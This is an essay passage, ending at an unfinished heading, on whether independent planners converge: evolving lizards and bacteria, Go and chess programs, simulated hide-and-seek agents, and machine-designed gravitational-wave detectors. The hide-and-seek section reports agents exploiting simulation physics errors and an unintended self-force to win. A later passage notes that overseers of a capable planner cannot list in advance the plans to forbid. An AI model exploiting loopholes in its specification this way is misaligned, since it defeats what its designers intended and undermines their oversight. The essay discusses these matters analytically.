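Anolis lizards of the Caribbean are among the best-known cases of repeated evolution. In *Contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards* (1998), Jonathan Losos and colleagues used body measurements to compare the lizards on the four islands of the Greater Antilles (Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico) and found much the same set of habitat specialists on each. For example, lizards that live low on tree trunks tend to have long legs, and those that live on twigs have short ones.

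Losos and colleagues used DNA to reconstruct the lizards' family tree and concluded that the specialists had evolved independently on each island. This rules out the simplest explanation from common descent, in which each type evolved once and then spread from island to island. If that had happened, the twig lizards of Jamaica and Cuba would be each other's closest relatives.

Convergence among anole lizards may partly reflect shared starting materials. The lizards all belong to one group and began with much the same body, so their evolution shows only what similar habitats do to anoles. Blount and colleagues report that convergence is common among close relatives and becomes less likely as lineages grow further apart. They contrast the woodpecker with the aye-aye, a lemur. Both locate grubs in dead wood, dig through the wood and pull the grubs out, but the woodpecker uses its beak, while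 the aye-aye, being a primate, uses its fingers. Whether their methods count as the same depends on whether one describes the steps or the tools.

People are more likely to notice and record two similar animals than two that solved a problem differently, so striking cases of convergence don't show how common it is. In *Replaying the tape of life*, a WashU news article about the review, Losos says convergence and its absence are both common in nature. He thinks biologists should stop adding more examples of each and try to explain why convergence happens in some cases and not in others.

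### Twelve populations of bacteria

Experiments can keep a full record of failures as well as successes. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone and gave each the same small daily supply of glucose. His laboratory freezes samples of each population every 500 generations and can revive them later. By the 2018 review, the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

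All twelve populations became much fitter than their ancestor, meaning better at surviving and reproducing in these conditions. They grew faster and had larger cells. Helpful mutations appeared in many of the same genes, but rarely as the same DNA change. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. Most reached very similar fitness on glucose, but small differences persisted, and the populations varied considerably when researchers tested them on other foods.

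Blount and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species. Fitness tends to change in the same way across populations, while the traits behind it vary more and the mutations vary most. There are exceptions, such as an experiment in which five populations of algae given extra carbon dioxide evolved two very different responses.

In another experiment, Michael Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations and started three new populations from each clone. They grew these 36 populations on a different sugar, maltose. At first the populations varied greatly in how well they grew on it, but within 1,000 generations their fitness had largely converged. A new environment can therefore erase some effects of history quickly. Other experiments suggest that it erases less when the populations have been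 apart for longer or have lived in more different conditions.

The most famous exception in Lenski's experiment is a population of *E. coli* that evolved to grow on citrate, which had been in the flasks all along for another purpose. *E. coli* normally can't do this when oxygen is present. The population gained the ability after more than 31,000 generations, and with a large new food supply, its numbers rose several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability by 65,000 generations.

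Either a single extremely rare mutation had occurred in that population, or the ability depended on earlier mutations that the others lacked. To find out which, Blount and colleagues (2008) revived clones frozen at 16 points in the population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. If one rare mutation were enough, clones from any period should have been about equally likely to evolve the ability. The ability reappeared only in populations started from clones of generation 20,000 or later, which implies that at least one earlier mutation had made it easier to evolve.

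Later research explains why the ability to use citrate was so hard to evolve, despite being so useful. The first, crude version helped the original bacteria only slightly, and bacteria that had it would have lost out to rivals that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Those improvements changed the bacteria so much that the crude version became harmful. Further mutations, some apparently connected with growth on acetate, made it slightly helpful again. By then competition from new glucose mutants had eased, and the citrate users survived long enough to improve.

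Twelve populations are a small sample. If each had the same independent chance of evolving the ability in that time, the 95% confidence interval for that chance, given one success, would run from about 0.2% to 38%. The replays are stronger evidence that history mattered, because they compare early and late clones directly. The experiment also shows that a highly rewarding solution can be available for tens of thousands of generations without most populations finding it.

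### Whether looking ahead makes planners more alike

Natural selection favours whatever works better now, so it does not favour harmful changes that would lead to improvements later. Biologists often picture this as climbing on a landscape where height stands for fitness. Small changes that lead uphill spread through a population. Large random changes usually lead downhill, as Dennett explains, because a population that has survived is generally near the top of some hill already. A population on a low hill can therefore stay there even if a much higher hill is nearby.

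In one of the bacterial populations, the lineage that eventually won had lower fitness early on than the one that later died out. Robert Woods and colleagues replayed the population's evolution and showed that the eventual winners were more likely to produce very helpful mutations later. Someone who compared only the lineages' fitness at the time would have picked the wrong one, though a planner who understood what each could become might have chosen correctly at the start.

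A row of nine sites with heights 2, 5, 8, 4, 1, 3, 6, 10 and 7 can illustrate how looking ahead affects agreement. A climber keeps moving to the higher neighbouring site until no neighbour is higher. A planner sees the whole row and goes to the site where the height minus the effort of getting there is greatest. One climber and one planner start at every site.

| Who is searching | End at the third site (height 8) | End at the eighth site (height 10) |
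|---|---|---|
| Climbers that see only the neighbouring sites | 5 | 4 |
| Planners that move freely | 0 | 9 |
| Planners that pay 0.5 for each step | 3 | 6 |

When moving carries no penalty, the planners all choose the same site, wherever they start. If each step reduces a site's value by 0.5, a planner at the third site does better to stay there, because the eighth would be worth only 7.5 after five steps. So foresight makes planners more alike when one solution is clearly better and easy enough to reach.

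Foresight can also make planners less alike. The planners in the example all see the same landscape, but real planners have to predict what lies across a gap. Two planners with different mistaken predictions may set off in different directions, though both would have stayed put if they could see only nearby points. A planner that can cross gaps also has more peaks to choose from, some of which may be equally good. And selection favours reproductive success in every lineage, whereas planners can have different goals. Convergent evolution is therefore more relevant to planners who share a goal than to planners in general.

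Learning within a lifetime is an intermediate case. Dennett imagines a trick that requires one exact wiring of the brain, so that an animal with nearly the right wiring does no better than one with a hopeless one. Selection can't approach such a trick gradually, because getting closer brings no advantage. But if animals can try out different wirings during their lives and keep the one that works, those born closer to it are more likely to find it. Suppose 20 connections can each be set in two ways, and an animal is born with some of them fixed correctly and tries 100 random settings of the rest. If only three are left to learn, it will almost certainly succeed. With ten left its chance is about 9%, and with all 20 it is about 0.01%. Selection then favours animals born with more of the right connections, so it can approach the trick gradually even when learning is only blind trial and error.

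Planners can also search for something that chance variation would rarely reach. The review mentions a later study in which researchers obtained more citrate-using *E. coli* by prolonged and intense selection for that ability. Bacteria have no such aim, and only one of Lenski's twelve populations evolved the ability without researchers selecting for it. If many research groups wanted citrate-using bacteria and knew of the method, they might well use it, but their agreement would be partly the result of reading the same papers.

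Whether independent solutions converge also depends on how much the route affects the result. Dennett compares long division with a program that writes verse. In long division, someone can guess a digit at random and correct it if it is wrong, so the guesses don't affect the answer. When a program begins a poem with a random noun, that choice affects everything that follows. Dennett quotes the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who thought that if Newton had not written his *Principia*, somebody else would have, probably within a few years, but that nobody else would have written Shakespeare's plays. In planning a bridge, different engineers should calculate the same load for a given beam, but an early choice between an arch and a cable can shape nearly every later decision.

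### Minsky's intelligible aliens

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, argued that minds with entirely separate origins would still share some ideas. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that people could talk with intelligent aliens who were willing to cooperate, for two reasons he called economics and sparseness.

Minsky's economic argument is that every mind has limited space, time and materials, and must manage them well to solve hard problems. That requires ways to represent objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations of them. A creature that treated each combination as new would hardly ever meet the same thing twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. Grouping features into objects solves this, so Minsky expects aliens to do it too. Because their resources are also limited, he expects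 them to break hard problems into easier ones and to plan before filling in the details.

Sparseness is the claim that when two fairly simple processes produce similar things, those things tend to be identical. Minsky tested this with his student Daniel Bobrow by listing the simplest possible Turing machines, abstract computers that follow a few rules for reading and writing symbols. Among the first few thousand, some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got trapped in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted in the same simple way, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky inferred that any different but similar way of counting must be far more complicated, so a mind searching through simple processes would find ordinary counting first.

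Minsky supports this with attempts to alter arithmetic. If someone decides that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 plus 5 must equal 3. He says such a system has some use in abstract mathematics but is useless for keeping track of real things. That seems too strong, since people use a similar system whenever they read a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because the hours start again after twelve. Aliens might well discover this system too, but it shows that an altered arithmetic can be simple and useful.

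The survey of machines was also small. In one common format with two symbols, there are 64 machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and nearly 17 million with three. A few thousand machines can show what the simplest ones do, but not whether sparseness continues among machines complex enough to plan. Which machines count as simplest also depends on the notation. A fixed-length program can translate any general-purpose notation into any other, but for tiny machines the translator may be longer than the machine. Aliens whose brains worked on other principles might therefore discover ideas in a different order.

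Minsky calls his own arguments very weak and points out several gaps in them. He says he sees no way to prove that every intelligent problem-solver must reduce hard problems to easier ones. He expects it because nobody had found an alternative of comparable power, which is the same kind of evidence as never having seen a plan that avoids a certain step. He adds that what makes two ideas similar depends on what one wants to use them for.

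Even if Minsky is right about all these ideas, they are tools for making plans, not plans. Two generals who share arithmetic, maps and a concept of cause can still fight very different campaigns. Minsky limits his claim to fairly early stages of a mind's development, when it is still concerned with survival and control of its surroundings. Aliens far beyond that stage might have concerns we could not understand. He also expects sparseness to fail at some point even for ordinary ideas, because complicated things allow many variations. Most plans for a difficult goal presumably allow many variations too.

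## What a deeper search finds under the same rules

Biological lineages differ in their ancestry, their surroundings and the variations they produce, so it is hard to tell how much of their similarity comes from searching well. Board games are easier to interpret. A beginner, a champion and a computer program all start chess from the same position, with the same legal moves and the same goal. If the game leaves few good moves, stronger players should agree more often, and a program that searches further than any person should mostly choose the moves the best human players already choose.

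### Rich domains

A deeper search finds nothing new in noughts and crosses. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and most people soon learn to avoid losing. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's account of its Go program, puts the number of possible board configurations at 10¹⁷⁰. That is more than the number of atoms in the known universe, so no person or computer can search them all.

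A domain is rich for a planner if the planner can't search it exhaustively for the best strategies and can't firmly rule out outcomes from the rules it knows. The opening of a Go game is rich for everyone, because nobody can prove who will win. The last few moves usually aren't rich for a good player, who can work out the result. Richness depends on the situation and the planner as well as the rules.

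An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't foresee all the strategies it might use there. This usually happens because the agent is more intelligent than they are. But Arbital adds that a less capable program can also surprise people if it searches a part of the domain that they handle badly. A surprising move is therefore only weak evidence that the player is strong.

In a more extreme case, the agent relies on facts that people don't know. Someone in the eleventh century might have understood a plan to cool a house with river water, but would not have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a good plan. This can't happen in Go or chess, where both players know all the rules, so a person with unlimited time could check any plan that a program finds.

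### Predicting the winner without the moves

Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital argues that anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well as it did, by making that move. So a person who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves, though she can still predict that it will beat her.

Elo ratings, which chess and Go players use to measure strength, make predictions of this kind precise. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected share of the wins is

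1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated two of DeepMind's Go programs using games with five seconds per move. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858, so the Elo formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero would win 87 games in 100. In a 100-game match with two-hour time limits, AlphaGo Zero won 89. The formula uses only past results and doesn't predict where either program will place its stones.

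Arbital's argument doesn't show that a strong player's moves are mostly unpredictable. Someone who would choose the champion's move in 57 of a game's 60 positions and blunder in the other three will probably still lose. So how often stronger and weaker players agree remains an empirical question.

### How often a wider search should change the plan

Suppose people have examined 1,000 plans for some task, and a program examines the same 1,000 and 9,000 more. If the extra plans are typically as good as the first 1,000 and no two plans are equally good, the program has a 90% chance of finding a better plan than people did and choosing it instead.

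A new plan can look nothing like the old one and still be hardly any better. If the plans' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 1,000 plans averages 0.9990 and the best of 10,000 averages 0.9999.

Experts don't examine plans at random. If they look first where good plans are likely to be, a program will keep their choice much more often than 10% of the time. Agreement between people and a stronger program can therefore mean that there are few good plans, that people have already found the right part of the search space, or both.

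### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on games between human experts, then had it play against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Go experts. DeepMind says the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, which Google Arts & Culture explains was AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a player was to choose it. AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves, but its search chose this one despite the low estimate.

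Google DeepMind gives the same 1 in 10,000 figure for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, a move that helped him win. People can evidently find such moves too, and AlphaGo had not found everything that mattered in Go. Surprises are also more common than the figure suggests. If a position has 200 legal moves that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, a player will make one of them about 2% of the time.

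Since AlphaGo learned from human games, copying could explain some of its agreement with people. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, began by playing at random and learned only from games against itself. A neural network gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win. A search then used these figures to explore promising continuations, simulating 1,600 lines of play for each move. DeepMind trained the network to match the moves the search had favoured and the results of the games. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

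Go professionals learn standard sequences of moves for the corners of the board, called joseki. Silver and colleagues show five joseki that AlphaGo Zero discovered for itself. Ten hours into training, the corner sequence it played most often was a weak one. At 47 hours it was one common among professionals, but AlphaGo Zero later played a variation that people had not known more often.

If training had stopped at 47 hours, the result would have looked like clear confirmation of a human plan. The human sequence was better than what AlphaGo Zero had played before but, by its later evaluation, not as good as what it found next. Agreement between two searches may therefore show only that both have reached the same stage.

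AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Human beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. Two planners can reach much the same knowledge by different routes, and if both stop early, they may know quite different things.

### How often strong players choose the same move

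Researchers have measured how often programs and people choose the same move in the same position. The Go figures in the table come from Silver and colleagues. The chess figures come from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) and are for Leela, an open-source program based on DeepMind's methods.

| Program | Whose moves it has to match | Share of moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Go network trained to predict the moves of amateurs | Go professionals | 54.3% |
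| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network, 3 days of training | Go professionals | 49.0% |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, 40 days of training | Go professionals | 51.3% |
| Leela, best result of any version tested | Chess players | 46% |
| Leela, version with a nominal rating of 2700 | Chess players rated 1100, 1500 or 1900 | 40% |

A Go player often has more than a hundred legal moves, so two players choosing at random would agree less than 1% of the time. AlphaGo Zero was trained without any human games, but it chose the same move as professionals about half the time. A network trained to imitate human players matched professionals only slightly more often, though one trained on professional games might have done better. The larger AlphaGo Zero network agreed with professionals slightly more than the smaller one, so further training did not simply take it further from human play.

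These figures probably overstate how much AlphaGo Zero and professionals agree on the moves that decide games. Many moves in Go are obvious replies to a threat, and each counts as much in the figures as a decisive move. The Go figures also cover only the network's first choice, before it searches ahead. Search raised the larger network's rating from 3,055 to 5,185, and the full program may depart from human play more often.

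A very strong version of Leela matched 40% of human moves at every level, from beginners rated 1100 to players rated 1900. This doesn't fit the idea that greater strength makes players more alike, since Leela should then have matched the stronger players more often. One possible reason is that stronger players get into more difficult positions, where it is harder to agree. Even a player rated 1900 is far below a grandmaster, so we can't infer much from these figures about the best human players.

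Hair's *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections* compares the moves chosen by 3,403 pairs of chess programs, enough for every pairing of 83. Hair describes the usual expectation that unrelated programs will choose differently when a position has more than one good move, partly because they evaluate positions differently. In his data, agreement falls slightly as the difference in rating grows, but one pair about 550 points apart still agreed on more than 60% of moves. The trend doesn't show that two strong programs agree more than two weak ones. Programs can also agree because their programmers borrowed each other's ideas, which has little to do with the game.

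Copying is an even bigger problem with openings. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* compares a human opening book with a computer's for 18 positions. Their moves overlap by 44% to 80%, with an average of 59%. But programmers often compile their programs' opening books from human games, so the overlap is poor evidence that people and programs reached the same moves independently.

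### When two moves are equally good

AlphaZero gives better evidence about openings because it learned chess entirely by playing itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) lists the 12 most popular human openings, each played more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero discovered all 12 and played them frequently during training.

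AlphaZero defeated Stockfish, a conventional chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero had learned which moves were worth examining. Here, a deeper search means one that finds better plans, whether or not it examines more of them.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared AlphaZero's training with five centuries of human games. They measured the variety of first moves by entropy, where b bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among 2^b moves. At the start of training, AlphaZero chose almost evenly among all 20 possible first moves. After a million training steps, the entropy in three runs was 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven or eight moves. Some of this variety comes from randomness that the researchers added to encourage exploration.

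Human players' first moves, by contrast, became more varied over time. In games recorded before 1800, first moves had an entropy of 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, the entropy of top players' first moves was 1.87 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among nearly four moves. The early figure rests on 135 games, but the change is large. As people learned more about chess, they found more good ways to begin, so the early agreement probably came from a shared tradition rather than a lack of good alternatives.

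McGrath and colleagues also compared four AlphaZero training runs that had the same rules and learning method but different random starting values. They examined how AlphaZero replied as Black to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening for White. In two runs, it gave 93% and 89% of its preference to the Berlin defence, which brings out a knight. In the other two, it gave 89% and 86% to a traditional pawn move. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies.

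These four runs are almost a direct test of what happens when two plans are about equally good. The planners were all strong and differed only by chance, but each settled firmly on one reply, and two chose each. More training would not necessarily have made them agree. Someone who had seen only the first two runs might well have concluded that chess forces strong players to use the Berlin defence.

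The runs were more alike in how they evaluated positions. McGrath and colleagues could often detect familiar chess concepts, such as king safety, from activity inside the network, and these concepts developed in much the same way in a second run. The values AlphaZero placed on the pieces also moved close to those in chess textbooks. A network may contain this information without using it as people do, but the result fits the view that the game largely determines what is worth having and leaves some freedom in how to get it.

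A deeper search can also find merit in a known plan that most people had underrated, as it did with the Berlin defence. Human experts long considered the defence slightly worse than the pawn move. It became fashionable after Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of McGrath's co-authors, used it at the highest level. AlphaZero came to favour it quite quickly in some of its runs.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

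If AlphaZero has useful knowledge that people lack, researchers may be able to extract some of it and teach it to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for patterns of activity in AlphaZero's network that corresponded to a plan in chess. They kept a pattern only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and if another AI system could learn from it. They then chose positions that illustrated each pattern.

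In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Chess players know how to regroup their pieces, but most wouldn't think of it in this position. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, while AlphaZero did not learn such associations from people.

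Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried other positions based on the same ideas. All four improved at finding AlphaZero's moves. The sample was small, and the researchers had already removed patterns that another AI system could not learn. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's play, but not how much of it they can learn.

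Go players seem to have learned from programs on a larger scale. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) reports that professional players' decisions became better and more novel after superhuman programs appeared. Even the moves that differed from the program's best choice improved sharply, so the players had not just memorised its answers. The study doesn't establish that novelty caused the improvement. Either way, human play after 2016 is no longer independent evidence of what people would choose without machines.

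### Hide-and-seek

People may know the rules of a physical world, even a simulated one, and still overlook what those rules allow. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored whenever all of them were out of sight, and the seekers scored whenever they could see a hider. The seekers could not move during the first 40% of each game. All agents could move objects and lock them in place but earned nothing directly for doing so.

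At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. After another 10 million, the hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there before building their shelters. The researchers expected this to be the last development.

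After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to move a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box across the floor to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they hid.

Baker and colleagues plot three independent runs against this six-stage sequence and report that all six stages also appear when each agent has its own network. The order is partly logical, because hiders gain nothing by locking up ramps until seekers use them. But all the runs used similar learning methods, so they don't show that a different kind of planner would discover the same strategies. Versions of the method that learned from smaller batches of experience never learned to lock up the ramps.

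Riding on boxes works because an agent in the simulation can apply a force to itself even when it isn't touching the ground. If it grips the box it is standing on, the box moves with it. The researchers had built this into the environment without realising what it made possible. Hiders also left the play area while shielding themselves with boxes, and agents exploited small errors in the simulated physics. A person who relied on experience with real boxes would probably not have tried any of this.

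The agents also surprised the researchers without using any such error. In another version of the game, hiders had to protect food scattered around the middle of the room. The researchers knew the rules and had thought about the problem, and they expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, and built a small fort around them. This plan is easy to understand in hindsight, since it met the same goal with much less wall.

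### Detectors for gravitational waves

One test comes from engineering, where human experts have spent decades designing detectors for gravitational waves. These waves are ripples in space and time that change distances by tiny amounts. LIGO, an observatory in the United States, detects them by splitting a laser beam, sending the two halves down perpendicular arms four kilometres long, and comparing the light that returns. Engineers have improved this layout in many ways and used computers to find the best settings for its parts, but a different layout might work better.

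Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a program to search among layouts as well as settings. Ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, too many to optimise one by one, so they simulated a large grid of optical parts whose settings could vary continuously. Making a mirror perfectly transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the program could turn one layout into another by small adjustments. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

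To make the comparison fair, Krenn and colleagues also optimised more than 50 settings of Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. Their search found over 50 designs that outperformed the optimised Voyager in simulation, most of them for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge. The best design for that purpose was 4.1 times as sensitive on average, so it could detect events 4.1 times as far away. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, it might observe nearly 70 times as many.

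Most of the machine's designs that the researchers examined in detail differed from the standard human design in the same way. They used two lasers, one for each arm, with a beam splitter at the corner where the arms met, instead of splitting one laser beam between the two arms.

The designs were not fully independent, so their resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems that the physics favours this arrangement. The program kept a shared pool of designs and repeatedly chose from it, favouring better ones, to find designs to improve. Some searches also started with designs developed for another frequency range. A feature that appeared early in one successful design could therefore spread to many others.

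The researchers could explain much of how the designs worked. One uses a filter in a way that resembles a method physicists had already proposed, and another extends a known technique for amplifying the signal with very light mirrors. To understand the designs, the researchers first had to remove parts that contributed little. For the neutron-star design, they accepted half the sensitivity for a simpler layout, so their explanation partly describes a less effective design than the one the program found.

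### Which results have been checked

How far a better score can be trusted depends on the test that produced it. Krenn and colleagues calculated each detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. When they used fewer, the program sometimes produced useless designs that were extremely sensitive only at those frequencies. The search also didn't account for thermal noise. The simplified designs had far too much of it, so the team had to redesign them with longer cavities. Nobody has built the detectors described in the paper, so their advantage over the human design remains a prediction.

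Riding on boxes passed a stricter test, because the simulation was the only environment where the agents had to succeed, though it would fail in a real room. In both cases the search did what the researchers had specified, and the result was surprising because the specification differed from what they had in mind. Such surprises are evidence about how people set problems, and only indirectly about whether hard problems have solutions that people have missed.

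Games give firmer evidence because the rules are complete and the score is the actual goal. AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier programs, but a win shows only that a series of moves was good enough to beat one opponent. It doesn't prove that any single move was the best available, and no one has searched Go far enough to know whether AlphaGo's move 37 was.

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof that an AI system writes in a formal language, however strange the proof is. The check can establish with certainty that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not whether a mathematician would have taken the same route. People who know the field have to judge that. A proof that nobody has checked may look original only because it contains a mistake.

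### When a deeper search keeps the human plan

Deeper search is most likely to confirm human plans where people have explored thoroughly, find out quickly when they are wrong, and have no equally good alternative. Chess players have compared pieces and openings over centuries of games, and AlphaZero arrived at similar piece values and discovered all 12 of the popular openings. Even in chess, the search confirmed a set of good openings more than any particular one.

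A deeper search tends to extend human plans that begin well but stop too soon. AlphaGo Zero's new corner variation is one example. Another is the retreating queen, which uses a familiar idea in a position where few players would consider it. Someone who knew the human plan could predict part of the new one, but not the improvement.

Replacement is most likely where people have kept to one family of plans and never seriously compared it with others. Detector engineers had optimised the settings of a single basic layout, and even perfect settings would not have led them to a different one. People may have good reasons to keep a familiar plan, since they understand its faults and already have the equipment. Simulated scores leave out both advantages, so some of the replacements that a search proposes will no longer look better once researchers include them.

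In most of these cases, people could understand the new plan once they saw it, but they might not have found it themselves. A grandmaster who follows AlphaZero's reasoning in a few minutes is examining one line of play that the program has already picked out. Before that, she had no reason to consider it ahead of all the others. For the same reason, someone overseeing a capable planner might be able to judge every plan it proposed but not to list in advance the plans she would want to forbid.

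## How different abilities change which plans work

A chess program and a grandmaster have the same legal moves. Outside games, planners with the same goal often have different actions available, and an action that both can take may be easy for one and prohibitively difficult for the other.

A new ability can make a plan work that didn't work before, or let a working plan use less time or other resources. The first kind of change adds to the set of working plans, so it can remove landmarks but not create them. The second leaves that set unchanged but can still change which plan makes the most sense. When there is a deadline or a limit on resources, though, using less can also make a new plan work. If the walk over the bridge takes four hours and darkness falls in three, a hiker who learns to walk twice as fast has a new way to reach the village before dark.

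### What particular abilities add

Speed mostly lets a planner carry out the same plans in less time. A planner that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person can check a long contract in minutes, but the person could have checked it too. Speed makes a plan possible when circumstances would change before a slower planner could act. If a mistaken price will last for a tenth of a second, only a trader whose program reacts faster than that can profit from it.

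Memory is harder to classify, because it adds plans if a plan is a rule for choosing actions, but not if a plan is a fixed sequence of actions. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, by the psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020), gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Any scrambled cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the fastest human methods take about 50. A person could easily make the 20 moves but has no usable rule for finding them. Human solvers instead memorise a few dozen to a few hundred standard sequences, using a method that a short booklet can explain. The shortest solutions have so little pattern that Griffiths describes them as stored in a gigantic lookup table. A complete table would need about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical programs combine smaller tables with search, which is still far beyond an unaided person.

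Copying makes some plans possible that no single person could carry out, such as those that require being in two places at once. It also changes which risks are worth taking. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger may not be so bad for a system that can pass on what it has learned to another copy. Suppose a route kills nine travellers in ten, and the goal requires only one to get through. A single traveller has a 10% chance of reaching the goal, while 20 copies have an 88% chance if they succeed or fail independently. Independence is a big assumption, because identical copies may well make the same fatal mistake.

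People already work in parallel, in firms and armies, so more parallel work mainly makes plans faster. The part of a job that must be done in sequence limits the speedup. If that part is a tenth of the job, 64 equally good workers finish nearly nine times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish more than ten times as fast. Human teams usually do worse, because their members have to explain things to each other. Copies of a planner that start with the same knowledge have less to explain.

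A program with direct access to software can edit a file, run a test and try again thousands of times a day. A person at a keyboard could do nearly all of this, but much more slowly. The program can't carry a parcel across town, though, so to get one delivered it has to find a person or a robot to carry it. Because the program can take some of the actions a person can, but not all of them, the result about added actions doesn't apply, and the program may face required steps that people don't.

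### Plans that fit human limits

Griffiths argues that human limitations give human intelligence its form. People must learn everything they know in well under a million hours of experience. Each person has one brain with a fixed capacity for computation, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. He derives many human traits from these limits, including learning from a few examples, breaking problems into parts, and relying on language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals.

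Machines don't have to share these limits. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Griffiths compares this to someone talking nonstop for more than 5,000 years. He accepts that a machine with similar limits to ours would probably come to resemble people in some ways. His example is a space probe that has to act on its own with little power and a slow connection to Earth. But engineers can usually design a machine for its task without imposing those limits.

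If he is right, a plan that everyone uses may reflect what people are like as much as what the problem requires. He thinks subgoals are an example. A planner with enough computing power could plan all the way to its final goal without them. Go experts found some programs' moves alien because they couldn't tell what subgoal the moves served.

No real planner has unlimited computing power, though, and subgoals greatly reduce how much it needs. With ten options at each step, there are a trillion possible 12-step plans. A planner that knows a good halfway point has to search only two stretches of six steps, or two million sequences. Without subgoals, a million times as much computing power would extend an exhaustive search only from six steps to twelve. More powerful planners will therefore probably still use subgoals, as Minsky expected aliens to, but they may space them further apart and choose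 ones that people wouldn't recognise.

People also save effort by leaving things out of their picture of a problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a simplified picture a construal, and define its value as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

Here c is the set of details the planner considers, and π_c is the plan that would be best if only those details existed. U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real task, and C(c) is the number of details in c. Someone moving a coffee table who ignores the couch has less to think about, but may fall over it.

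In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 on-screen mazes, each with seven obstacles. They then rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. Ho and colleagues had used the formula to calculate which obstacles a planner should consider, and people were generally more aware of those.

To test whether people simply remember obstacles close to their path, the researchers designed mazes where some obstacles affected the choice of route but were far from the best route. The formula still predicted which obstacles people remembered. It also helped to explain their memories after the researchers controlled for the answers of two other groups, one that looked at the same patterns without planning a route and one that followed a trail along a route somebody else had chosen. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until people pointed at them with the mouse. People were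 more likely to look at the obstacles that the formula weighted more heavily, and looked at them for longer.

The formula defines a good construal but doesn't explain how people find one. The researchers' program planned a route for each of the 128 combinations of the seven obstacles, much more work than planning once with the whole maze. People presumably use a shortcut, which Ho and colleagues leave to later research to identify. The mazes were also small and fully visible. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the model to driving, where a driver who thinks only about the car she is overtaking may hit another in the passing lane.

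The formula also implies that planners who need less effort to attend to details should consider more of them. In the mazes, it subtracts one point for each step and one for each obstacle considered. An obstacle is worth considering if doing so saves three steps, but not if it saves half a step. If the formula subtracted only a tenth of a point per obstacle, saving half a step would be enough, and the planner might find a slightly shorter route that a person had sensibly ignored. On a task with thousands of relevant details, many small savings could add up to a very different plan.

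### A rewrite that became worth doing

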